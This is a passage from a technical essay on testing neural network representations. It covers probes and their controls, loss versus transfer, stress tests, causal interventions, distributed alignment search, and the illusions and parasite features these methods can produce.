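The control also has to match the shortcut the researcher is worried about, which for a probe on sentences may be something other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning would lead to the correct answer when inserted into the model. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gave all states at the same position the same random label. A second shuffled the real labels among the states at each position.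 All 50 probes at the paper's main layers beat the second control, with an average lead in AUROC of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using information beyond position.

Comparing a probe on the trained network with one on an untrained encoder or on the raw input shows whether training made the information easier to read. A network with random weights preserves much of its input. In Sevetlidis's synthetic task, a probe read the level slightly better from an untrained network than from the trained wide classifier.

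The number of training examples limits a probe as much as its architecture does. A linear probe can generally fit any yes-or-no labelling of its training examples if the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are examples. A ResNet-50 represents each photograph with 2,048 numbers, so a linear probe would be perfect on 2,000 training photographs even with random labels, and only its accuracy on new photographs is informative.

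### Equal loss and unequal transfer

Engineers need most of these tests because a lower pretraining loss does not always mean better transfer. Saunshi and colleagues found contrastive encoders of different architectures with similar losses but very different accuracies. Liu, Xie and colleagues later produced the same effect in language models within a single architecture family (*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, 2022).

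Their models had to predict a hidden word from the rest of the sentence. The text was artificial. One kind came from a random grammar, another from a process that moves between hidden states and emits a word from each, and a third from OPT, an existing language model, restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. Since Liu, Xie and colleagues knew how the text arose, they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 for the grammar. They then made models with nearly the same loss and different transfer in three ways:

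1. They kept training after the loss had stopped falling, and downstream accuracy continued to rise.
2. They used larger models. At nearly the same loss, linear-probe accuracy rose by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three kinds of text.
3. They added a second training objective designed to damage downstream performance without raising the loss.

The table shows the third case for a transformer with 235 million parameters. The downstream tasks were to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure. The bottom row shows a hypothetical network whose representation of a sentence is just the list of correct word probabilities.

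| Network | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the damaging objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Correct probabilities as representation | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

One theory of why language models are useful assumes that a linear head can solve downstream tasks from the true word probabilities. The bottom row shows how well this works on these tasks. The perfect model transfers worst and ordinary training does much better, so some of what makes a trained representation useful is not in the model's outputs, at least not in a form that a linear head can read.

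Liu, Xie and colleagues explain the differences by flatness. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. If every weight at a minimum shifts by a small random amount with variance $\sigma^2$, the loss rises by about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H),$$

so a small trace means a flat minimum. On a third grammar task, the ordinary network had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, and the damaged one had 19.3 and 50.2%. As models grew, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 while probe accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

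Ordinary training tends towards flat minima because it estimates the gradient from a small random batch of sentences. In language modelling, the estimates stay noisy even at the lowest possible loss, since even a perfect model can't predict the next word with certainty. Liu, Xie and colleagues prove that this noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. As a result, the weights drift along the set of minima towards a smaller trace. The proof assumes that the minima form a smooth surface and covers the limit of very small training steps. This drift would explain why training past convergence helped.

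Flatness can't be the whole reason for better transfer, though. Suppose a network with two weights computes $abx$ and should output $x$, with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. Every pair with $ab=1$ is a perfect solution, but the trace of the Hessian at these solutions is $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 for $a=b=1$ and about 16 for $a=4$, $b=\tfrac14$. The hidden activations $ax$ of these two networks differ only by a factor of four, so an unpenalised linear probe works equally well on both. Flatness may still be a useful sign of better transfer among networks from similar training runs.

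The paper proves a link between flatness and transfer only for a toy language whose strings contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network can fill in a hidden bracket either by counting the others or by combining many random features. The flattest solution is to count, and counting still works on the downstream task, which uses unbalanced strings.

These results all occurred near the lowest possible loss, which Liu, Xie and colleagues could not reach on real text. They accept that pretraining loss generally correlates strongly with downstream performance. A model with a much lower loss is still likely to be better, but loss is a poor way to choose between models whose losses are nearly equal.

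### Bringing the sources' minima together

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, report a similar effect on real training data in models with up to 3 billion parameters. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights, $\mathcal L_T$ the loss on a new task and $\theta_T$ the nearest weights that minimise it. Then

$$\mathcal L_T(\theta)=\mathcal L_T(\theta_T)+\tfrac12\,\lVert\theta-\theta_T\rVert^2\times(\text{curvature of }\mathcal L_T\text{ between them}).$$

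Flatness concerns the curvature. Nexus, an addition to the training algorithm, is meant to reduce the distance.

Pretraining data come from $K$ sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics, and training lowers the average of their losses. A given average can come from weights that lie close to every source's own minimum, or from a compromise that is far from all of them. Suppose the loss on source $k$ is $c+\tfrac a2\lVert\theta-\theta_k\rVert^2$, the minima $\theta_k$ scatter around their mean with variance $\sigma^2$, and the new task is one more draw of the same kind. Training settles on the average of the minima, and the expected losses are

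$$\text{training: } c+\frac a2\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)\sigma^2,\qquad \text{new task: } c+\frac a2\Big(1+\frac1K\Big)\sigma^2.$$

The gap is $a\sigma^2/K$. With $a=1$ and $K=10$ sources, reducing $\sigma^2$ from 2 to 0.5 narrows the gap from 0.2 to 0.05. If the training loss stays the same, the new task's loss is 0.15 lower at $\sigma^2=0.5$.

This is called out-of-distribution generalisation in the theorem, but the theorem assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training sources. It also assumes equal curvature in every direction. A second theorem allows the curvature to differ between directions, but its bound on the gap is then looser. If the largest curvature is ten times the smallest, the bound is more than a thousand times what it would be for equal curvature.

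Finding every source's minimum during training would take far too much computation, so Nexus takes a series of small steps, each on one randomly chosen source, and passes the total movement to the ordinary optimiser as if it were a gradient. This favours weights at which the gradients of different sources point the same way. Under certain conditions, that alignment keeps the sources' minima close together.

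At 3 billion parameters, Nexus left the pretraining loss nearly unchanged but lowered the loss on out-of-distribution data by 0.012. Accuracy improved by up to 15.0% on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 4% on the programming test HumanEval. Because the loss is an average per token, a small reduction can add up over a whole solution. If the loss fell by 0.012 on each token of a 200-token solution, the solution would become $e^{200\times0.012}\approx 11$ times as probable.

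### Breaking a correlation on purpose

Transfer tests usually draw their examples from data in which the correlations from training still hold. In the Waterbirds dataset, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training photographs. A classifier that is right on 99% of the matching photographs and 40% of the others would score 96% on a test set with the same mix, but 69.5% on one with equal numbers of each.

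A stress test for a suspected shortcut needs examples in which the shortcut varies independently of the label, and separate results for each combination of the two. If the examples are edited, they need to include some where the shortcut agrees with the label and some where it doesn't. Every bird in Waterbirds is pasted onto its background, whether or not the background matches, so the pasting itself can't explain why mismatched birds are harder to classify. Rare combinations also need enough examples, because with 240 photographs and an accuracy near 60%, sampling error alone is about 6 points either way.

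When a classifier fails the test, the encoder may not represent the bird well enough, or the last layer may rely on the background instead. Retraining only the last layer, on images in which bird and background are unrelated, helps distinguish these explanations. This retraining was enough to fix the classifiers that Kirichenko and colleagues studied, so their encoders already represented the bird well enough.

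A small calculation shows why a head would prefer the shortcut. Say that the encoder provides two yes-or-no readings. The one from the bird matches the label 90% of the time and the one from the background 95%, and for a given label their errors are independent. The best head under cross-entropy adds up the log-odds of the readings:

$$\text{bird: }\log\frac{0.90}{0.10}\approx2.2,\qquad\text{background: }\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx2.9.$$

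When the bird and the background point to different labels, the classifier follows the background, so it is right on 95% of photographs like those in training and on none whose background doesn't match the label. If we refit the head on data where background and label are unrelated, the background's log-odds drop to $\log(0.5/0.5)=0$. The new head follows the bird and is right 90% of the time for every combination of label and background.

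The original head was therefore the best head for the training data, and an engineer who compared the two on ordinary held-out photographs would have kept it. Real networks fail less completely, since a clearly visible bird can outweigh the background. A failure after retraining would be harder to interpret, because the encoder might lack the information or encode it in a form that a linear head can't use.

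Stress-test results can also differ between training runs that look equally good. D'Amour and colleagues, whose 2022 work Sevetlidis cites, use the term underspecification when a training procedure can return many predictors that have similar accuracy on familiar data but behave differently after deployment. This differs from the fiber criterion, which concerns different encoders behind one predictor. Sevetlidis's Waterbirds networks are an example of underspecification. Their average accuracy was nearly the same across random seeds, but their worst-group accuracy varied widely. A stress test of one network is therefore weak evidence about another network from the same procedure.

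Researchers can also test language models on sequences that break regularities in their training data. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) studies models fine-tuned only on valid plans. It gives them sequences that contain invalid actions and checks whether their token probabilities distinguish valid actions from invalid ones. It separately uses linear probes to test whether the models' activations encode which actions are valid.

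### A network that predicts orbits

Johannes Kepler predicted planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their orbits, long before Newton's law of gravitation explained them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of simulated orbits. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions ($R^2>0.9999$).

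Their test, the inductive-bias probe, examines what the network learns next. It starts from a postulated world model, a function $\phi$ that assigns each input a state. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers generate many small datasets whose labels depend only on the state, fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each, and compare its predictions $\hat y$ on new inputs. With a finite number of states and yes-or-no labels, there are two scores:

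$$\text{R-IB}=\Pr\big[\hat y(x)=\hat y(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big],\qquad \text{D-IB}=\Pr\big[\hat y(x)\ne\hat y(x')\mid\phi(x)\ne\phi(x')\big].$$

R-IB measures whether the network treats inputs in the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes inputs in different states. A network that gives every input the same answer gets a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero, so both are needed.

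Orbits have a continuous range of states, so Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an oracle that receives the true state. Over 100 datasets, the network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. It also performed poorly when they fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on the planets of our solar system. They then fine-tuned it on the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a short formula that matched its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and one formula was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions.

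They ran the two-score version on transformers trained on the board game Othello and on moves along a line with five positions. In the scores below, 1 is perfect. The untrained networks started from random weights and received only the fine-tuning.

| Task | Transformer | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | Untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Othello | Pretrained | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Five positions | Untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 |
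| Five positions | Pretrained | 0.483 | 0.677 |

On Othello, the pretrained transformer had an R-IB of 0.703, no better than the untrained network, so pretraining did not improve its ability to treat equal boards alike. Pretraining also made it worse at telling different boards apart, although its top choice was a legal move about 90% of the time. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group boards that allow the same legal moves. This makes sense, because predicting the next move does not require telling those boards apart.

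Two papers from 2026 dispute what the orbit experiment shows. Internò and colleagues repeated it and fitted a linear probe for the force to the frozen activations. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw inputs and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. They argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. Speed and distance from the star became harder to decode during fine-tuning, but mass did not. The fine-tuning examples all had the same star mass, and Internò and colleagues attribute the loss to this narrow range.

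The comparison with raw inputs supports their claim that the frozen network makes the force easier to decode. But they chose the layer for the probe by its results on the same 50 test sets, which inflates the score, and an average error of 24.5% is far from matching Newton's law. Narrow data may not be the full explanation, since fine-tuning on 10,000 solar systems also failed. The two findings are compatible in any case, because a probe can decode the force from a network that doesn't build on it when learning something new.

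In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to how the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Tokens for neighbouring bins start with unrelated vectors, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. The published network learned this only roughly; the best linear readout of a coordinate from its token vectors had an $R^2$ of 0.86.

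Liu, Sanborn and colleagues then trained small transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the past positions to make the networks more robust to their own prediction errors. What a linear probe could decode depended on how many past positions the network received. With two, the probe recovered the force almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.999$) and the parameters of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100, it recovered the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The network given 100 positions, which encoded Kepler's ellipse better than Newton's force, also predicted orbits more accurately.

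The result for two positions needs some care. For a planet of unit mass and a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\vec r_{t+1}-2\vec r_t+\vec r_{t-1}\approx(\Delta t)^2\,\vec F_t.$$

The left side is a weighted sum of the network's two inputs and its correct output. A linear probe can therefore read the components of the force from any layer that holds these three positions precisely, even if the network never computes the force as a separate step. The magnitude of the force isn't such a sum, so the probe's success there is better evidence that the network computes the force, but it still shows only that the force is decodable. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues list the reliance on linear probes as a limitation.

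### What a pass and a fail establish

| Test | What a pass supports | What a fail leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe that beats its controls | The property is linearly decodable | The network may encode it nonlinearly |
| Few-shot probe | A few labels are enough to find the property | Other variation may swamp it |
| Full fine-tuning that beats training from random weights | The pretrained weights help in learning this task | Fine-tuning may have erased useful information |
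| Stress test | The output withstands the loss of this correlation | The encoder may lack the intended feature, or the head may ignore it |
| Inductive-bias probe | The network learns new tasks in terms of the postulated state | The state may still be decodable |

None of these results shows that the original network uses a feature in its representation. Probes and fine-tuning replace the original head, and fine-tuning also changes the encoder, so any mechanism found afterwards may not have existed in the original network.

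A stress test keeps the original network, and a failure on mismatched backgrounds can show that the output depends on the background in the photograph. But a new background alters activations throughout the network. Suppose a probe finds a direction that separates water from land. The stress test would give the same result whether the head relies on that direction or on information about the background elsewhere in the representation. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to change the activations along that direction while leaving the photograph unchanged.

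## Testing whether the network uses a feature

The simplest test of whether a network uses a feature is to delete the feature from the activations and see whether the output changes. More informative tests replace the feature with its value on another input. Some of these also search for the coordinates in which the replacement has the predicted effect, but a flexible enough search can make almost any hypothesis look right.

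### Deleting a direction

Suppose a linear probe reads the background of a bird photograph along a direction $u$ of length 1. Ablation removes that component from the representation $h$ and lets the rest of the network run as usual:

$$h'=h-(u^\top h)\,u.$$

Some researchers set the component to its average value instead of zero, since the network may never produce a zero there.

The toy head from the previous section adds $\pm2.2$ for the bird and $\pm2.9$ for the background. For a waterbird on land, the score is $2.2-2.9=-0.7$, so the head outputs "landbird". Deleting the background leaves a score of 2.2, which changes the output to "waterbird". If the head gave the background no weight, the score would be 2.2 with or without the deletion.

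An output can also change because the deletion damaged the network in some general way, so researchers delete random directions for comparison. If the output doesn't change, the network may still use the feature, because it may hold the same information along other directions. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models can compensate for deleted components.

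Amnesic probing, which Elazar and co-authors introduced in 2021, deals with redundant copies of a property by removing the property more thoroughly. One way is to fit a linear probe, delete the direction it uses from the activations, and repeat with new probes until none does better than guessing. The rest of the network then runs on the reduced activations. If a language model still picks the right verb form after losing all linearly decodable information about whether the subject is singular or plural, it must be using something else, possibly a nonlinear encoding of the same property.

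This procedure also removes anything that predicts the property. In the Waterbirds training data, a probe can predict the background with 95% accuracy from the bird alone. Probes will therefore stay above chance until the procedure has also removed the information about the bird, and the classifier would then fail even if it had never used the background. Researchers can avoid this by using data in which the bird and the background are unrelated.

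Deleting information can show that it matters, but not what the network does with it. Deleting the subject's number should leave a language model unsure whether to write "is" or "are". Changing the number from singular to plural should make it write "are", which is a more specific prediction.

### Swapping instead of deleting

An interchange intervention replaces part of the activations on one input (the base) with the same part from another input (the source). This is also called activation patching or resampling ablation (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). The inserted values are ones the network produces, which may not be true of zeros.

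The test needs a hypothesis about how the network computes its answer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, used a standard task called indirect object identification. A sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm uses one inner variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name.

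One interchange intervention goes as follows:

1. Take the sentence about Juana and Kristi as the base. As the source, take "Friends Anna and Tom found a book at the shop. Anna gave it to", in which the person named first is the giver.
2. Run the network on the source and save the part of the activations that might hold the variable.
3. Run the network on the base up to the same layer, and overwrite that part with the saved values.
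4. Let the remaining layers run, and record the name the network outputs.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm. It still has Juana and Kristi as the names, but now treats the person named first as the giver, so it outputs "Kristi".
6. Check whether the two outputs agree.

"Kristi" isn't the right answer to either sentence, so the network can't produce it by ignoring the swap, which would give "Juana", or by copying the source's answer, "Tom".

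Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of test pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1\big[N(b_i\leftarrow s_i)=A(b_i\leftarrow s_i)\big].$$

Here $N(b_i\leftarrow s_i)$ is the network's top output on base $b_i$ after the swap from source $s_i$, and $A(b_i\leftarrow s_i)$ is the algorithm's output after the same swap. If the variable has the same value in base and source for half the pairs, a swap that has no effect on the network scores 50% when the network solves the task.

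The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction. An algorithm $A$ is an abstraction of a network $N$ if some map $\tau$ translates network states into states of the algorithm, and a matching map $\omega$ translates interventions, such that

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)\big)=\mathrm{Run}\big(A_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ under consideration. Intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. IIA checks this equation at the output, for a sample of swaps.

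### Searching for the coordinates

A network rarely encodes a variable in neurons that encode nothing else. Suppose two neurons encode a subject's number $n$ and gender $g$ as $(n+g)/\sqrt2$ and $(n-g)/\sqrt2$. The base sentence has $n=-1$ and $g=1$, so its neurons are at $(0,-1.41)$. The source sentence has $n=1$ and $g=1$, so its neurons are at $(1.41,0)$. Replacing the base's first neuron value with the source's gives $(1.41,-1.41)$, which decodes to $n=0$ and $g=2$ and matches neither sentence. If we first rotate the activations by 45° (and flip one axis), $n$ and $g$ each have their own coordinate, and we can swap the number without changing the gender.

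Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and other co-authors published in 2024, learns such a rotation. Let $Q$ be a matrix that rotates or reflects the activations, and let $Q_k$ be its first $k$ rows. Swapping the first $k$ rotated coordinates and rotating back gives

$$h'=h_b+Q_k^\top Q_k\,(h_s-h_b),$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source. The network's weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only $Q$, to lower the cross-entropy between the network's output after a swap and the output the algorithm predicts. The IIA comes from pairs the search hasn't seen.

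In the original test, a small network was given two pairs of objects and had to answer "yes" if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. For two equal shapes followed by two different faces, the correct answer was "no". The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues recount that the 2024 study could not find this algorithm in groups of individual neurons, but did find it after a rotation.

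Distributed alignment search (DAS) optimizes the same score that researchers then cite as evidence, though they measure it on different pairs of inputs. The search may find a variable that the network uses, or it may find an intervention that changes the output through a pathway the network never uses otherwise.

### Dormant directions

Makelov and co-authors described such a route in 2024. Take a representation with two coordinates, $(x,z)$. The first is $-1$ for one class of inputs and $+1$ for the other, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on every ordinary input, but later layers would respond if it moved, so it is dormant. Swapping $x$ alone has no effect on the output, and swapping $z$ alone replaces a zero with a zero. Now swap along the diagonal $u=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with base $(-1,0)$ and source $(1,0)$:

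$$h'=(-1,0)+\big(u^\top(2,0)\big)\,u=(0,1).$$

The dormant coordinate is now 1 and the output changes. Someone running a search would conclude that the network uses the class along this diagonal, although the information in $x$ never reaches the output in normal operation. Makelov et al. call this an interpretability illusion.

Wu and co-authors replied that a swap isn't wrong just because part of it changes coordinates that later layers don't use. Suppose the network encodes the class along the diagonal, as $(-1,-1)$ or $(1,1)$, and later layers use only $z$. Swapping along the diagonal then exchanges exactly what the network encoded, including the part in $x$ that has no effect.

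In the genuine case, $z$ already separates the classes on ordinary inputs, so swapping $z$ alone also changes the output. If $z$ is dormant, swapping either part of the direction alone doesn't change the output. Splitting a successful direction into its parts and swapping each one separately can therefore expose this kind of illusion.

### Any network and any algorithm

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites activations in coordinates meant to match the algorithm's variables. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, without any such restriction, a suitable map exists for any algorithm and any network under five conditions:

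1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs have different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interchange interventions, including nested ones, but not arbitrary values that no input could produce.

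The map works much like a lookup table. Since the activations identify the input, the map can put the algorithm's variable in one block of coordinates and everything else about the input in another. A swap may then create a combination that the network cannot represent, such as Juana and Kristi with the person named first as the giver. The inverse map must turn this combination into some activation vector, and it can be chosen so that the network outputs "Kristi" for that vector, since condition 3 ensures that such a vector exists. The network doesn't need to keep track of who gives what, because the map encodes that information.

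Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained such maps, using invertible neural networks, on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Even with random weights, models of every size reached 100% IIA on indirect object identification. These models can't do the task, so they violate condition 5. That condition is necessary for a perfect abstraction because swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so a network that gets the input wrong will still get it wrong after the swap. But when the two inputs differ, training the map can change which activations the swap produces.

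They then tested the 410-million-parameter model throughout its training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. One- and two-layer maps reached perfect IIA only later. The IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy and was close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Simpler maps can therefore reach high IIA as training continues, which suggests that the model gradually arranges the information in a form they can use.

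More powerful maps can also hide real differences between layers. On the pair-matching task, IIA with rotations was much lower in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers, so someone using only rotations would conclude that the two equality checks happen early. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

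Sutter, Minder and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps can miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps find every variable everywhere, and there is no accepted limit on a map's complexity. Researchers met the same problem with probes, which can also memorise. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because the scores of these maps follow the model's ability more closely, but they say they can't justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may partly learn the task too.

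### Control and explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but reject the conclusion that causal abstraction is empty. They hold that a network implements an algorithm if we can use the algorithm to control the network and predict what would happen under each intervention. Even a contrived map makes this possible, and the proof shows in principle how to construct one. They add that constructing one is hard in practice. For one pair-matching algorithm, whose first step is to copy the first object, all the maps that Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained stayed near 50% accuracy.

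They illustrate how permissive their definition is with a circuit that computes only the final answer and whether the first pair matches. It never computes whether the second pair matches, but comparing the two stored values recovers this, because the final answer equals the second pair's result if the first pair matches and is its opposite otherwise. After this recoding, the circuit counts as implementing the algorithm that checks both pairs. But to change only the first pair's result, an experimenter has to set one stored value and also rewire how the circuit computes the other.

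Geiger and colleagues grant that many people would not want to say the circuit really uses that algorithm. They explain this reluctance by distinguishing implementation from explanation. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on untested inputs, on looser versions of the task, and after further training. If a child who can compare shapes and faces also learns to tell up from down, the algorithm predicts that she can solve the same puzzle with arrows. They cite work by Huang and co-authors in which linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

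Under this defence, a causal test requires more than a high IIA. The language-model maps of Sutter, Minder and colleagues performed well on new sentences with familiar names, but had a low IIA on sentences with names absent from the maps' training data. Those maps explain very little by the standard that Geiger and colleagues propose.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that linear maps can also find features the network doesn't use. Imagine a language model that picks the verb from a number coordinate, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. It also has a gender coordinate, at $-3$ for masculine subjects and $+3$ for feminine ones, which plays no part in choosing the verb. All the test sentences have singular subjects, so number is always $-1$. In the order (number, gender), "the man" is at $(-1,-3)$ and "the woman" at $(-1,3)$. Swap along the diagonal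 $u=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with the man as base and the woman as source:

$$h'=(-1,-3)+\big(u^\top(0,6)\big)\,u=(-1,-3)+(3,3)=(2,0).$$

The number coordinate has moved from $-1$ to $+2$, and the verb changes from "is" to "are". The reverse swap takes the woman's number coordinate to $-4$, so her verb stays singular. The map has only used the difference in gender to push the number coordinate, but the experimenter seems to have found a variable that makes verbs plural for women. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It links a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs, to a steering direction, which changes the output, although the network doesn't connect the two.

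Makelov's illusion is a special case in which later layers completely ignore the discriminative direction and the steering direction is dormant. In this example, the model uses the number coordinate all the time, and gender may well be useful for other purposes, such as choosing "he" or "she". A check for dormant coordinates would therefore miss the problem.

A rotation limits how far the swap can move number. If the swap direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the gender axis, number moves by $\sin\theta\cos\theta$ times the difference in gender, which is at most half of it. With gender at $\pm0.5$, number could rise only from $-1$ to $-0.5$, and the verb would stay singular. A general linear map can multiply the difference by any factor $\lambda$. Suppose the verb is reliably plural when number exceeds 0.5 and reliably singular when it is below $-0.5$. Flipping the verb means moving number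 from $-1$ past 0.5, so when gender differs by 6, we need $6\lambda>1.5$. The verb must also stay singular when two subjects of the same gender have gender readings that differ by $s$, so we need $s\lambda<0.5$. Some $\lambda$ meets both requirements whenever $s<2$.

The general theorem has the same form. It requires a steering direction, a discriminative direction that isn't parallel to it, and enough separation between the classes compared with the variation within each. The network's ordinary outputs must also match the algorithm's, a condition the published statement leaves out. Without this condition, swapping an input with itself is a counterexample. A model that correctly writes "the woman is" doesn't meet the condition for the invented rule, but a model that adds correctly can meet it for a hypothesis about carrying.

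### Verbs and sums

The experiments used maps that rotate the activations and then apply an invertible linear map to two of the coordinates, which makes them only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Pythia-1B, such a map let the subject's gender control the verb's number. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

To see how the map worked, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved prompts to points throughout the learned plane and recorded the output at each. The map separated masculine and feminine subjects along one diagonal, while the boundary between singular and plural outputs crossed the other. For genuine number agreement, the same kind of map put singular and plural subjects in the regions that produce matching verbs.

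Two-digit addition is a more realistic case than the nonsensical rule about gender. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of the sums right, and a plausible hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying the one. If the base is $27+64=91$ and the source is $18+11=29$, which has no carry, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in an earlier benchmark, but the more flexible map found it, with the strongest effect at layer 20.

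Several results suggest that this carry variable is a parasite. Maps of this kind, using the same difference between sums with and without a carry, could also learn to shift the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy for each, even though no sensible method of addition would add 3, for example, when it carries. The prompts and outputs also had the crossed arrangement seen in the gender experiment. Deleting the learned plane reduced accuracy on ordinary addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points.

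The deletion result is the weakest of these. The drop of 0.3 points is small but larger than the spread for random planes, and the model may have compensated for the loss. A random plane is an easy comparison, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions it contains on average only 0.05% of the variance. Being able to shift the answer by any amount is better evidence, because it shows that the score for 10 has little to do with carrying. The paper acknowledges that the model may still encode a carry variable nonlinearly.

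They also concede that "causally unrelated" has no exact definition for directions in a network. They suggest it should usually be enough that the concepts have nothing to do with each other, like gender and verb number, or that moving along one direction doesn't affect the output boundary along the other. For carrying, the concepts are clearly related, so the diagnosis has to rely on the measurements.

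Testing on new inputs doesn't always expose a parasite. In another experiment, a map let the topic of a sentence control the sentiment that Llama 3.1 8B reported. Swapping food for entertainment pushed the verdict towards "negative" or "positive" regardless of the adjectives. On test sentences whose nouns and adjectives were all new, the swap made the intended verdict 37 times as probable relative to the other, on average. Geiger and colleagues' standard still helps here if it includes ordinary behaviour, because the rule about topics wrongly predicts the model's verdicts without an intervention. The standard doesn't settle the carry case, because the hypothesis there predicts the right sums.

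### When the meaning survives a change of representation

Even when a causal test has correctly found a concept in one network, a second training run may arrange the same information differently, so an intervention that worked on the first network may not mean the same thing in the second. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study this problem in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* for concepts that each occupy a block of coordinates. Some learning methods offer block identifiability, meaning that separate training runs recover the same blocks but may order them differently and use different coordinates inside each one.

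They prove that such differences do no harm if the experimenter keeps track of which block belongs to which concept. A change of representation $T$ preserves every causal abstraction built on the blocks exactly when

$$T=\sigma\circ D,$$

where $D$ applies any invertible map inside each block, and $\sigma$ reorders the coordinates.

Mixing the blocks can break the correspondence. Suppose one network stores two concepts as binary coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$, and another stores $y_1=x_1\oplus x_2$ and $y_2=x_2$, where $\oplus$ is 1 if its arguments differ and 0 otherwise. The second network keeps the same information, since $x_1=y_1\oplus y_2$. But setting $x_1$ to 0 in the first network corresponds to copying $y_2$ into $y_1$ in the second, so the experimenter can no longer set the first concept by writing a fixed value into a single coordinate. Some abstractions survive mixing, but only the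 family $\sigma\circ D$ preserves all of them.

Zaghw and colleagues illustrated the result with small autoencoders trained on synthetic data with two blocks of two variables. Of ten models trained in addition to a reference model, four reconstructed the data well enough to keep. The researchers chose an edit to one concept in the reference model, translated it block by block into the four kept models, and compared the decoded outputs with the correct ones. The normalised squared error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstructing an unedited input. The architecture matched the process that generated the data, and the researchers used the known concept values to identify the blocks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether such blocks can be found in a language model.

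The theorem also assumes an exact abstraction, and it doesn't distinguish faithful features from parasites. It doesn't guarantee that block edits carry over between two language models with identical outputs, because the models' last representations can differ by any invertible linear map, which may mix the blocks. A variable that a rotation isolates in one model may then need a more general linear map in the other, and parasites are easier to find with such maps.

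### Choices to make before the test

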